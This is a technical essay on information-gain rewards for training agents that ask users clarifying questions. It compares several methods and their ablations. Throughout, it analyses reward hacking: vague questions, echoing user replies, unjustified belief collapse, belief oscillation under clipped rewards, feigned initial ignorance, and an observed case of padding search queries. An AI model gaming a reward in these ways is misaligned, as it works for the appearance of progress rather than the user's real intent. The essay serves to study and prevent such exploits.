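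In the flight example, this change cuts the reward for "Anything else?" from 1 bit to zero, so the specific question earns more reward. But "No, that's all" is false when the customer still has details to give. A policy trained on many such replies may learn to ignore them, even though a real customer who says this usually means it. Answering "Could you be more specific?" instead would withhold the same details without being misleading.

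With the strict customer, the average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 by step 200. The log-probability of the customer's goal before the question stayed roughly level, while the log-probability afterwards rose above it. Deng and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the clarifier was drawing out more evidence. But vague questions to a cooperative customer would also draw out evidence and could produce the same curves. To tell which is happening, a developer has to read the questions or change the customer.

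### What the ablation isolates

Deng and colleagues compared their clarifier with several alternatives, using Qwen3-8B as the agent that carries out the tasks. They trained on retail tasks only, so the airline tasks test whether the skill transfers. Success rates are in per cent:

| Clarifier | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Average | Clarifier turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
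| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained without the before-and-after contrast | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |

The judge, a language model that ranks the candidate questions, did as well as the full method on the retail tasks. The two differed only on the airline tasks, by between four and five tasks out of 50. The test also leaves little room for improvement. When the customer stated everything at the start, the agent succeeded on only 18.0% of tasks, so complete information added only 2.6 points. Results with five different agents are more persuasive. Their average success rate was 23.6% without a clarifier, 23.0% with an untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier, and 27.3% with the trained one.

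None of these clarifiers trained with the standard customer, so the comparison is between rewards and doesn't show how much the strict customer contributed. To measure that, researchers would need to train two clarifiers with the same reward, one with each customer, and then test each clarifier with both customers.

The five-point gap between the last two rows is hard to explain. Without the contrast, the reward is the log-probability of the customer's goal after the question and reply. The full method also subtracts the goal's log-probability before the question, but this value is the same for every question in a group, so it should cancel when the questions are compared. In the shoe exchange, for example, the question about payment beats the request for confirmation by 0.704 with or without the subtraction.

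The two versions could still differ in how they scored a decision not to ask. If the version without the contrast kept the usual score of zero for not asking, every question would score lower than that, because the log-probabilities are negative. Yet that clarifier intervened more often than the one trained with the full method. Some other difference in the set-up, or variation between training runs, could explain this. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the contrast itself matters.

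### Vague questions under InfoPO

Kong and colleagues tested whether InfoPO also rewards vague questions. They sorted questions into targeted ones, which ask for a predefined piece of information such as an order number, and generic ones, such as "Could you tell me more?" They did this for the full method and for a version without the gate, which normally reduces the weight on information when outcomes vary within a group:

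| | Full method | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Mean information reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Mean information reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, matched for response length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

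The length-matched comparison checks whether one kind of question earns more reward just because it leads to longer responses. Under the full method, matching widened the reward gap from 0.156 to 0.319, as would be expected if generic questions earned part of their reward through length. The correlation between response length and reward was 0.157 with the gate and 0.352 without it.

The full method didn't collapse into vague questions, but generic questions still earned more than half as much as targeted ones. The formula for the information reward is the same in both columns and the policy is different, which suggests that the policy learned to prefer targeted questions from the task outcomes rather than from the information reward. The gate also never exceeds one half, so unless Kong and colleagues compensated, removing it at least doubled the weight on information, and the heavier weight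 alone could have caused some of the damage.

The shares in the top two rows would be easier to interpret alongside the overall frequency of each kind of question. Some generic questions are also sensible. "How can I help you today?" counts as generic, but it may be the best way to start a customer-service conversation.

### Repeating the user's reply

InfoPO compares the probability of the policy's next action with and without the user's reply, so a policy could in theory raise the reward by repeating what the user said. Suppose the policy asks about window seats and the user replies, "Yes, I like looking at the mountains." The policy then writes, "You like looking at the mountains", followed by an equally long sentence that doesn't depend on the reply. If each repeated token has a probability of 0.9 with the reply in view and 0.001 when a placeholder replaces it, the token contributes $\log_2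 900 \approx 9.8$ bits. The second sentence contributes nothing, so the average over the whole message is 4.9 bits per token.

Now suppose the user names a day and the policy writes a ten-token search for Monday flights. Only the word "Monday" depends on the reply. The policy gives that word a probability of 0.95 after seeing the reply and 0.5 without it, so the word contributes 0.93 bits, or 0.09 per token over the whole search. The remark about mountains, which has nothing to do with the flight, earns about fifty times as much.

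A better placeholder wouldn't solve this. If the user might make any of eight equally likely remarks about the view, a policy that repeats the remark creates 3 bits of mutual information between the user's reply and the policy's next action, while the day provides only 1 bit. A reward for belief in the true flight would give no credit for the remark.

InfoPO makes the exploit less direct by crediting the reward to the question that drew the reply, so that reward doesn't reinforce the repetition that produced it. A policy that already repeats replies would learn to ask questions that draw long, unpredictable replies. Repetition could still become more common if a message both repeats one reply and asks another question, because that message gets credit when the policy repeats the next reply too. This would happen only if a policy that has repeated one reply in a conversation is more likely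 to repeat another.

Simply removing repeated words from the calculation would do harm, because an agent that looks up an order has to copy the order number the user gave, and the reward should count that copying. In Kong and colleagues' diagnostics on τ²-Bench, valid tool calls depended on the preceding observation about twice as strongly as valid actions did overall (0.553 against 0.275), probably in part because of copied details.

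No published experiment appears to test for the exploit. InfoPO's messages became shorter during training on all three of its benchmarks, but this is only weak evidence that the exploit didn't occur. The reward is averaged per token, so a short repetition gets as much reward as a long one.

Simulated users can also invent irrelevant details. In a customer-service test by Auzina and colleagues, an agent trained on outcomes alone had to find out why a car was vibrating. It spent 17 of its 20 questions on the make and model, and the simulated customer variously called the car a Honda, a Toyota Corolla and a Toyota Camry. The fault was a worn engine mount. No information reward caused this behaviour, but InfoPO's formula could have rewarded each reply for changing the agent's next question.

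### Narrow guesses that draw extra facts

An answerer can also reveal too much in response to a narrow question. Auzina and colleagues tested their agents on Guess My City, a game in which the agent has 20 questions to identify the answerer's home city. The answerer is prompted to be as informative as possible and to add some information after a wrong guess.

In one game, the city was Ujjain in India, and the agent trained with the belief reward asked whether the city was in the state of Karnataka. If India's 28 states were equally likely, a plain yes or no would give about 0.22 bits of information. The answerer said no, but added that the city was associated with the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival, and the Mahakaleshwar temple. The agent named Ujjain in its next question and won on its ninth question.

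The agent trained on outcomes alone was less able to use such hints. When it asked about Kerala, the answerer volunteered that the city was in central India near the river Kshipra, which runs through Ujjain. The agent asked about five more wrong states before the right one, and took 16 questions in all.

These were tests, so the hints could not have affected training, which used Twenty Questions with an answerer whose prompt forbids extra hints. Training with the talkative answerer would have removed much of the incentive to ask good questions. Suppose a traveller responds to "Is it the Thursday evening flight?" with "No, I have a meeting at noon on Monday, so I need the morning flight." That reply removes all 2 bits of uncertainty, and the traveller could have given it after any other wrong guess. If most questions draw a complete answer, they earn nearly the same reward, and group-relative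 training magnifies whatever small differences remain.

### Testing with a different answerer

One way to detect dependence on a particular answerer is to replace it after training. Auzina and colleagues did this with their 4-billion-parameter Twenty Questions agent. They also disabled the software checks that supplemented the answerer's judgement. The success rates in per cent were:

| Answerer | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain in points |
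|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.34 | 35.65 | 22.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.49 | 31.18 | 13.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.48 | 37.64 | 21.16 |

The paper describes the agent's performance as robust, and it was robust with DeepSeek as the answerer. With Qwen3-235B, the agent succeeded more often before reinforcement learning than it did with the training answerer, Qwen3-14B, but less often afterwards. Qwen3-235B was therefore not simply harder to play with, and part of what the agent learned may depend on how Qwen3-14B replies. All three answerers were restricted to the same kinds of reply, so this comparison doesn't test the more important change from a talkative answerer to a guarded one.

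Kong and colleagues came a little closer to testing that change. They trained InfoPO with GPT-4o-mini as the user, then tested it with GPT-4.1 as the user and, separately, with GPT-4o-mini under rewritten prompts. In the rewritten prompt for the collaborative programming benchmark, the user is told to ask for more detail when a question is too vague and to volunteer further information when the agent is making progress. The average score barely moved, from 0.480 to 0.483, so the policy doesn't seem to have relied on vague questions there, although the volunteered information could have hidden a loss. On τ²-Bench, the score rose from 0.173 to 0.203 with rewritten prompts and to 0.215 with GPT-4.1. Kong and colleagues attribute such gains partly to simulated users making fewer mistakes.

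Simulated users often make mistakes on these benchmarks. *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer test of tool-using agents, cites τ²-Bench's finding that the user simulator inherited from τ-Bench made errors in 40–47% of conversations. In τ²-Bench's new telecom tasks, which constrain the simulated user more tightly, the error rate was 16%. Tighter constraints can therefore make a simulated user more accurate as well as harder to exploit.

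### The cost of a guarded user

A strict simulated user can discourage good open questions along with vague ones. Suppose that when an agent asks real travellers "Which flight would you like?", 60% give both the day and the time, 30% give one of them, and 10% give neither. The question yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5 bits on average, more than the 1 bit from asking about the day. If the simulated user rejects the question as too broad, the policy gets no reward for it and learns to ask about the day and the time separately. Real users then answer two questions where one would often have been enough. In the object-guessing experiments by Hutson and colleagues, agents did far better with open questions than with yes-or-no ones, which suggests that the loss could be large.

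"Which flight would you like?" is open but not vague, since it names the choice the user has to make. A simulator told to deflect vague questions has to distinguish the two. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses a simulator that answers only what the assistant asks, one detail at a time, and deflects open-ended questions. A language-model judge audited 667 answers to each of two trained assistants and found that only 1% and 3% of the details were volunteered. Over 80% were given in response to questions that named a topic but not the exact property, like "What about the timing?" instead of "Which day?"

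The study reasonably concludes that the assistants were not simply exploiting the simulator. Although the simulator was instructed to reveal one detail at a time, 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% of its answers to the other contained two or more hidden details. This leniency may have been useful, because it let the assistants benefit from moderately broad questions that real people would probably answer too.

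Transcripts from Auzina and colleagues show that agents can keep asking narrow questions after the rules change. The prompt for Guess My City invites open questions, such as one about the city's cuisine, but all three agents in the published games asked only yes-or-no questions. One of them had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so the habit came at least partly from the earlier fine-tuning on Twenty Questions. But when a later task's prompt required an open question, the agent trained with the belief reward asked one, beginning with the user's monthly income and expenses.

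Specific questions also miss information that the policy doesn't know to ask about, which for a flight might be that the traveller is bringing a cello. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who asks only where a candidate has worked before and whether they know Python. Such a checklist leaves no room for unexpected discoveries that could lead to new questions. This is an argument for open questions, not an experimental result, because their simulation leaves out the wording of questions.

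A simulated user can be guarded and still helpful. The user in *MultiVerse* answers direct questions from a list of hidden facts and declines anything else, but it may correct the agent if the agent states a wrong value and can still change the action. This is closer to how a real customer behaves. These corrections would need monitoring in training, because a policy could state guesses just to have the user correct them.

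A developer would have to hold the amount of available information constant to measure the downside of strictness itself. *RLVER* (2025), on training empathetic agents, describes such a comparison. Its challenging simulator must not reveal the user's hidden objectives, but it gets extra character and background details so that it can still provide roughly as much information as the ordinary version.

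Simulated users should be as guarded as real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that simulators volunteer more information than people do, which supports making them more guarded, but it doesn't establish how people respond to a vague question. Developers could measure those responses in real conversations and give the simulated user the same habits. If people volunteer a missing detail one time in five, "Anything else?" would gain 0.2 bits on average, both in training and in use. The policy would then have reason to ask it only when a specific question had less than a one in five chance of naming a missing detail, for example at the end of a conversation when every obvious question had been answered.

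## Scoring belief in the true intent instead of certainty

A realistic simulated user does not stop a policy from becoming confident without evidence. If the true intent is known during training, the system can discourage this by rewarding the policy for raising the probability it assigns to that intent. Hu and colleagues train their search agent InfoReasoner this way.

### InfoReasoner's two rewards

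InfoReasoner answers questions by searching a collection of documents. To score a search, the training system compares the model's belief about the answer when it sees only the question, written $B$, with its belief when it also sees the documents from that search, written $C_t$. It estimates each belief in four steps:

1. It samples 12 short answers from the model and records the probability the model gave each one.
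2. A separate language-inference model compares every pair of answers and links two of them if each implies the other, as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" do.
3. Answers linked directly or through other answers form a class $c$, and the belief in a class is the sum of its answers' probabilities.
4. The system finds the class $c^*$ that matches the correct answer.

The certainty reward is the drop in entropy across all the classes:

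$$r_t^{\text{ent}} = H\big(p(\cdot \mid B)\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid C_t)\big)$$

The reward used in training looks only at the correct class:

$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid C_t) - \log p(c^* \mid B)$$

Hu and colleagues note that the entropy version can reward a model for becoming "confidently wrong". In one of their cases, the agent was asked whether *Instinct* and *Popular Mechanics* are both magazines. Its search returned a song called "Instinct", and it wrongly answered no. The correct-answer reward for that search was −0.915, which, with natural logarithms, is the score for a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.2. Hu and colleagues describe the case as a rise in uncertainty, but that fall would lower the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the entropy reward would have been positive.

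The total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus a weight times the average of $r_t$ over the attempt's searches. Without the information term, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 29.9% on seven question-answering benchmarks. With weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, it averaged 32.7%, 31.5%, 34.6%, 30.4% and 32.0%. Every weight improved the average, but the scores vary so irregularly that much of the 4.7-point gain at 0.6 could be luck. None of these runs used the entropy reward, so the case for preferring the correct-answer reward rests on the formulas, not on an experimental comparison.

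The sampling procedure can miss a correct answer that the model rarely gives. If the model gives it 5% of the time, 12 samples miss it in 54% of cases. The estimated probability is then zero, and its logarithm is undefined. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, and any minimum that an implementation substitutes for zero will largely determine the size of the reward. Sampling and comparing answers also made training take 1.9 times as long. IGPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids both problems by measuring the probability of the stored answer directly, but it counts only one wording of that answer.

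Averaging over searches can also fail to reward a second useful question. Suppose a policy asks about the day and then the time of day, and the system scores each reply against the original request. Each reply earns 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit, the same as for asking only one of the questions. Only the outcome reward favors asking both.

### Why the logarithmic score punishes a collapse

The logarithm of the probability given to the true intent is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest probabilities get the best score on average. Write $p(y)$ for the actual chance that $y$ is the true intent, given what the user has said, and $b(y)$ for the policy's belief. A dishonest belief falls short of an honest one by

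$$\sum_y p(y)\log p(y) - \sum_y p(y)\log b(y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,b) \ge 0$$

The shortfall is zero only when $b = p$. It cannot be negative because $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, which gives

$$\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{b(y)}{p(y)} \le \sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{b(y)}{p(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y b(y) - \sum_y p(y) = 0$$

The reward also subtracts the previous turn's log-probability. That number is already fixed when the policy forms its new belief, so it doesn't affect which new belief scores best.

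This shortfall turns the collapse in the window-seat example from a gain of 1.76 bits under the entropy reward into an average loss of 2.99 bits.

The reward uses the logarithm of the probability because rewarding the probability itself would encourage overconfidence. If 40% of travellers want Monday morning and 20% want each of the other three flights, an honest belief gives the right flight an average probability of 0.28, while complete certainty about Monday morning gives it 0.40. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the practical objection that a model that starts with almost no chance of producing the reference answer learns nothing from the plain probability. Squared-error scores are also proper, but they require the policy's belief in every intent, while the logarithmic score requires only its belief in the true one.

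#### Two adjustments that spoil the score

Developers often divide the log-probability of an answer $y$ by its length in tokens, $L(y)$. The score is then no longer proper when the possible answers differ in length, because the belief that scores best is proportional to $p(y)/L(y)$ instead of $p(y)$. If two flights are equally likely, and one takes two tokens to name and the other six, the policy scores best by putting 0.75 on the flight with the shorter name.

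Group-relative training can do more harm, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose Monday morning has a 60% chance of being right and the other three flights share the rest. In a group of five attempts, four keep these probabilities after a useless reply and one collapses onto Monday morning. The collapsed attempt gains 0.69 bits if Monday morning is right and loses 3.74 if it is wrong, an average loss of 1.08 bits. But all five attempts share the same true intent, so the other four earn equal rewards, and the collapsed attempt's advantage is +2 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong. Its average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = +0.4, so training reinforces the collapse.

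Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the information that a wrong guess loses more reward than a right one gains. With this arrangement of attempts, collapsing onto one intent therefore gains on average whenever that intent is right more than half the time. Differences between the other attempts would weaken the effect. Subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as some versions of group-relative training already do, would remove it. No published experiment appears to test whether the division makes policies overconfident about hidden intents.

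### Delta-Belief-RL

Auzina and colleagues built Delta-Belief-RL around the same rise in log-probability and trained it on Twenty Questions. The agent asks yes-or-no questions to find a secret noun, and a Qwen3-14B model answers. After each reply, the training system appends the words "Is the secret" and measures the probability $b_t$ that the agent would continue with the secret word. The reward for a turn is

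$$r_t = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\max\left(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\right) + r_{\text{penalty}}$$

A win adds 2 points. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The training system compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other attempts at the same word.

Before training, Auzina and colleagues checked whether belief gains tracked progress. They had Qwen3 models follow games played by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The Qwen3 models' belief in the secret word rose from turn to turn, and it rose more in games that DeepSeek won. In another test, agents drafted eight questions each turn and asked the one that would most raise their belief in the secret word. They won more games at all three model sizes. Choosing questions this way requires knowing the secret word, so it can't be done in real conversations, but the result is direct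 evidence that questions with large belief gains are useful.

They first fine-tuned two agents on example games, then trained them by reinforcement learning on 1,000 words. Success rates on unseen words, in per cent, were:

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 9.97 | 13.34 |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | 16.54 | 24.36 |
| Reinforcement learning with the belief reward | 24.80 | 33.72 |

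An appendix table gives 35.65% for the larger agent with the belief reward. DeepSeek-V3.2 managed 14.35% without special training.

The outcome-only agents had the same penalties, and Auzina and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for each size, so they didn't neglect the baseline. But the two groups differed in more than the belief reward. The belief-trained agents received one advantage for each turn, while the outcome-only agents received one for a whole game, so part of the gap of eight or nine points could come from comparing turn by turn. A separate comparison suggests that the belief term does help, since success on the training words was highest with every part of the reward included.

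With up to 128 attempts at each word, the belief-trained agents still found more of the words than the agents they started from, so the gain doesn't seem to come only from making the agents more likely to give answers they already favoured. They also made good use of extra turns. When the limit rose from 20 questions to 50, the larger agent's lead over outcome-only training reached 26 points.

#### Transfer to other tasks

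Auzina and colleagues then tested the agents on tasks outside their training. The lead over outcome-only training, in percentage points, was:

| Task | Cases | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 185 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Customer service | 200 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| Murder mystery | 50 | 24.5 | 28.5 |

On a fourth task, in which the agent asks about a user's background before giving advice, scores improved by up to 15%.

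Of these tests, customer service is the closest to finding out a hidden intent, and a lead of 11 points on 200 cases is encouraging. The murder mystery has the largest lead but is the least convincing test, because an agent could win by accusing the suspects one after another. Each case has at most five suspects, the agent has 20 steps, and a wrong accusation doesn't end the game. The belief-trained agents had also learned in Twenty Questions to name several candidates in a single question.

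#### The weight and the clipping

Training collapsed when the weight $\lambda$ on the belief term was 0.5 or more. It was stable at 0.05 and worked best at 0.1. The logarithms of the belief changes ranged from about −22 to 24, which helps explain these results. A value of 24 would add 12 points at a weight of 0.5, six times the reward for winning, but only 2.4 points at 0.1.

Auzina and colleagues also compared ways to limit the effect of these large changes. Counting only increases gave the best and most stable training. A variant that also rescaled the increases did slightly worse. Leaving the changes unmodified, squashing them into a fixed range, and measuring them with a lagged copy of the policy all did noticeably worse. They report that the unmodified changes included large negative values that could outweigh the reward for winning.

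### The cost of counting only increases

Clipping negative changes to zero improved training, but it removes the protection that the logarithmic score provides. A policy that collapses onto Monday morning keeps its gain when it is right and loses nothing when it is wrong:

| Question and update | Counting rises and falls | Counting only rises |
|---|---|---|
| Day, Bayesian update | +1 bit | +1 bit |
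| Window seats, belief unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Window seats, belief collapse | −2.99 bits | +0.49 bits |

The collapse gains 1.96 bits one time in four, for an average of 0.49 bits, or 0.34 in the natural-log units (nats) that Auzina and colleagues use. This is still less than a good question earns. If the belief is accurate beforehand, an unjustified change can earn at most 0.53 bits on average in a single turn. This is because a policy that raises its belief in a set of intents whose total chance of being right is $q$ can expect to gain at most $q\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which peaks at 0.53.

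The limit doesn't hold over several turns, because a belief that has collapsed is no longer accurate. The policy can then move the belief back and forth and earn the same rise repeatedly, with large swings earning the most. Suppose the belief collapses onto Monday morning and then returns to its starting value of 1/4 for each flight. The policy earns 1.96 bits from the collapse if Monday morning is right, and 4.64 bits from the return if it isn't. The average is 3.97 bits, about twice what an honest policy earns for identifying the flight.

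A developer might try to stop this by rewarding the policy only when its belief in the true intent reaches a new high. That would prevent it from being rewarded twice for the same rise. But a policy that became confident in each flight in turn would eventually reach a belief of 0.97 in the right one and receive 1.96 bits of reward without learning anything.

#### What limited the damage in Delta-Belief-RL

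Several features of the training probably kept Auzina and colleagues' agents from learning to oscillate. Each turn gets credit only for its own change in belief, so a turn on which belief falls gets no credit for the later recovery, and it scores worse than turns in other attempts where belief rose. Clipping would be riskier in IGPO, which also credits each turn with the rewards of all later turns.

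The outcome reward is also large enough that, with belief gains weighted at 0.1, a belief would have to grow by a factor of nearly 500 million to match the reward for a win. This keeps training focused on winning as long as some attempts in a group win and others lose. When every attempt loses, their rewards differ only in belief gains and penalties. Before reinforcement learning, the larger agent failed all eight attempts at 63% of the test words, so groups without a winner may have been common early in training, although the researchers chose training words of moderate difficulty.

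The turn penalty makes small swings lose points overall. Doubling a belief earns 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 points, but the penalty for the two turns needed to lower and restore it is 0.10. The full collapse and return earns an average of 0.28 points for the same penalty, so it would still produce a net gain. The penalty also has to make long games score worse than short ones, because a flat deduction from every attempt still in progress at turn ten would cancel out when the training system compares those attempts with each other. Auzina and colleagues found that, of all the terms meant to stabilise training, the turn penalty mattered most.

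#### Experiments with penalties for lost progress

In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a failure that clipping could also cause. They trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game and rewarded them for completing subtasks, rather than for a model's belief. When they rewarded progress and ignored setbacks, the number of rewarded events per attempt rose from 8.6 in the first half of training to 17.3 in the second, while the success rate fell from 17% to 14%. When they punished setbacks without rewarding progress, the success rate stayed near 3%. Counting both avoided both failures. The agents may have been undoing and redoing the same subtasks, though we can't tell that from the number of rewarded events.

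In later runs, Chen and colleagues capped both gains and losses at 0.3, which did less harm. This cap can also leave an agent with a net gain if one large loss is followed by several small recoveries. But across 57,600 attempts, agents broke and repaired a subtask in only 1.2–1.5% of cases, and this did not become steadily more common during training.

Their search agent shows why a reward for progress must be combined with an incentive to finish. Without a reward for committing to an answer, the agent eventually made three searches on every validation question and answered none correctly. With that reward, it scored 41.6% on held-out questions, against 39.5% for the baseline.

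*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It rewards search agents for finding documents that raise the probability they give to the correct answer, compared with reading random documents. The gain is negative when the retrieved documents leave that probability lower than random ones do. When negative gains counted in full, the agent searched less and less, because an agent that doesn't search can't lose reward for a bad search. Its average score was 0.391, compared with 0.430 when negative gains were reduced to a tenth and 0.403 with no information reward. Ignoring negative gains also did worse than reducing them to a tenth.

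A Bayesian agent would have no reason to avoid searching, since evidence never lowers its expected log-probability for the truth. Language models update less reliably. In one case from Liang and colleagues, the agent looked up the year the Eiffel Tower was completed and found a correct document that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The extra date lowered the agent's average log-probability for "1889", so the sensible search scored −0.24. The researchers therefore ignore all changes smaller than 0.5. A user's reply could have the same effect if it mentioned a flight the user doesn't want.

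Counting a tenth of each loss reduces the incentive to collapse but doesn't remove it. In the window-seat example, the collapse to 0.97 then earns 0.14 bits on average instead of 0.49. For a policy that favours one flight and splits the rest equally, the most profitable belief in that flight is

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + 3\lambda_-}$$

where $\lambda_-$ is the share of each loss that counts. This gives 0.77 when a tenth counts, 0.63 when a fifth counts, and the honest 0.25 only when losses count in full.

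Full penalties don't always cause problems. IGPO and InfoReasoner both keep negative rewards, and both did better than training on outcomes alone. A developer could start with full penalties, track how often the agent asks questions, and reduce the penalty only if the agent starts to ask fewer.

### Feigned ignorance

Even with losses counted in full, a policy can raise its total by starting lower. Over a whole conversation, the rewards add up to

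$$\log b_T(y^*) - \log b_0(y^*)$$

If two policies both end with a belief of 0.9 in the right flight, one that started at 0.25 earns 1.85 bits (1.28 nats) and one that started at 0.05 earns 4.17 bits (2.89 nats). The second policy earns more even though it is no more likely to book correctly.

A model can start with a low belief in the true intent without falsely claiming ignorance, because language models spread probability over everything they might write next. A model might give each of the four flights 0.05 and the remaining 0.8 to other text, such as another question. If it then became certain to name a flight but still had no preference among them, each would rise to 0.25 and the true one would gain 2.32 bits. When the possible intents are known, the training system can prevent this gain by dividing each intent's probability by the total for all of them.

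As with the entropy reward, the policy can exploit the starting point only if its own text affects the first measurement. InfoReasoner and Delta-Belief-RL both take that measurement before the agent has written anything. The problem can return on later turns in Delta-Belief-RL, because each turn's reward is measured from that attempt's own previous belief. If belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on the sixth turn of one attempt and from 0.05 to 0.9 on the sixth turn of another, the rewards for that turn are 0.85 and 4.17 bits. Training reinforces the second attempt's sixth question more strongly, even though the first attempt may have asked better questions earlier.

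An agent that starts with little belief in the truth can also gain a lot and still answer wrongly. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, reports an average total gain of 4.06 for attempts that ended in a correct answer and 2.10 for those that ended in a wrong one. If these gains are in natural logarithms, 2.10 multiplies the probability of the truth by about eight, so it could rise from 1% to 8% and still be far below the probability of a wrong answer.

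#### Paying the belief back

A standard method rewards progress without changing which behaviour is best. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions and credits them to a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues. The reward must be the change in a bounded score of the conversation so far, discounted at the same rate as other rewards, and the score must be set to zero at the end.

If the score is the log-probability of the true intent, with a floor to keep it bounded, setting it to zero at the end removes the policy's final belief from the total reward. Without discounting, that total is $-\log b_0(y^*)$, which is the same for every attempt that starts from the same belief. The intermediate rewards still indicate which questions helped, but the policy has no incentive to ask an extra question that raises its belief from 0.9 to 0.99 if it would book the same flight anyway.

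Neither IGPO nor Delta-Belief-RL subtracts the final belief in this way, so both still reward a high final belief as well as the outcome. The theorem also assumes that the score depends only on the conversation, but a self-measured belief depends on the policy's weights too, so the score changes during training.

#### Longer queries for a larger bonus

An agent can still exploit a reward based on the true answer if the training system distributes that reward badly. Liang and colleagues add the information reward to the tokens of the search query. When every token received the full reward, the agent learned to write abnormally long queries, and its average score fell from 0.430 to 0.408. Dividing the reward by the query's length removed the incentive. This is one of the few exploits observed in training with this kind of reward, and a policy that asks users questions could pad its questions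 in the same way.

### Unknown intents and several acceptable answers

All of these rewards require knowing the user's true intent during training. A simulated user's instructions contain it, but records of real conversations often don't show what the user wanted. A completed booking is some evidence of intent, although the user may have settled for the wrong flight.

SIOP rewards belief in the answer that each attempt eventually gives, so it doesn't need the true answer. Hu and colleagues show that this becomes the ordinary correct-answer reward if all the weight is on the group of answers containing the correct one. Otherwise the logarithmic score doesn't protect against gaming, because the policy influences which answer is scored.

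A file of true intents can also train the wrong beliefs if it doesn't match what real users want. Suppose a developer writes 70% of the training tasks around the Monday morning flight, while real travellers want the four flights equally often. The logarithmic score then trains the policy towards a belief of 0.7 in Monday morning before it asks anything. With real travellers, this belief scores 0.62 bits worse on average than an even one. The score rewards beliefs that match the training tasks, so their mix of intents has to be realistic.

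Auzina and colleagues warn that training towards a single reference answer may reduce the variety of an agent's answers on tasks with several good solutions. Such training can also teach the agent to ask needless questions when a user would accept more than one outcome. Suppose a traveller would be happy with either Monday flight, but the simulated user's instructions list only the morning one. After the simulated user says "Monday", the agent can earn another bit by asking about the time of day, because the simulated user will answer "morning" where a real traveller would say that either is fine.

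When a question has several valid answers, Liang and colleagues average the log-probabilities of those answers. This would penalise a harmless choice between the two Monday flights, both of which are acceptable. If the policy moves from 0.5 on each flight to 0.98 on the morning one and 0.02 on the evening one, the average falls by 1.84 bits.

Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm works better:

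$$r_t = \log\sum_{y \in A} b_t(y) - \log\sum_{y \in A} b_{t-1}(y)$$

Here $A$ is the set of acceptable intents. The reply "Monday" raises their total probability from 0.5 to 1, which gives a reward of 1 bit. Choosing between the two flights or asking about the time then gives a reward of zero. InfoReasoner already adds probabilities this way for different wordings of the same answer. Extending the method to different flights requires the developer to record every flight the traveller would accept.

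## Measuring belief with a model the policy cannot change

A policy rewarded for belief in the true intent gains nothing from certainty alone. But most of these methods still measure that belief with the policy's own weights, so every update changes the measurement along with the behaviour. CIGAsk, by Li and colleagues, measures belief with a frozen reference model instead.

### How CIGAsk scores a question

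Li and colleagues train mainly on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial tables and text in which about 16% of queries are ambiguous. One query asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The user means 2019, so the correct answer is 73,260. At each turn the policy can think, ask a question or give its answer. When it asks, the training system scores the question in four steps:

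1. GPT-4o, playing the user, replies from a written statement of the intent.
2. The frozen reference reads the conversation, including the reply, and the system records the log-probability it gives to the correct answer.
3. The reference reads the same conversation with only the reply removed, and the system records the log-probability again.
4. The system subtracts the second number from the first, clips the difference to between −0.5 and 2.0 nats, multiplies it by 0.3, and credits the result to the question.

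Write $h$ for the conversation up to and including the reply $u$, and $y^*$ for the correct answer. Before clipping, the gain is

$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

Suppose the reference model assigns the answer 73,260 a probability of 0.45 without the user's reply. The policy asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 0.9. The gain in log probability is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In the published example, an untrained model asked for more context, and the user only repeated the query. That reply would have barely changed the probability, so the reward would have been close to zero.

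This gain can't teach the policy when to ask, because an attempt without a question has nothing to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of each attempt, based on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous:

| | Policy asks | Policy doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
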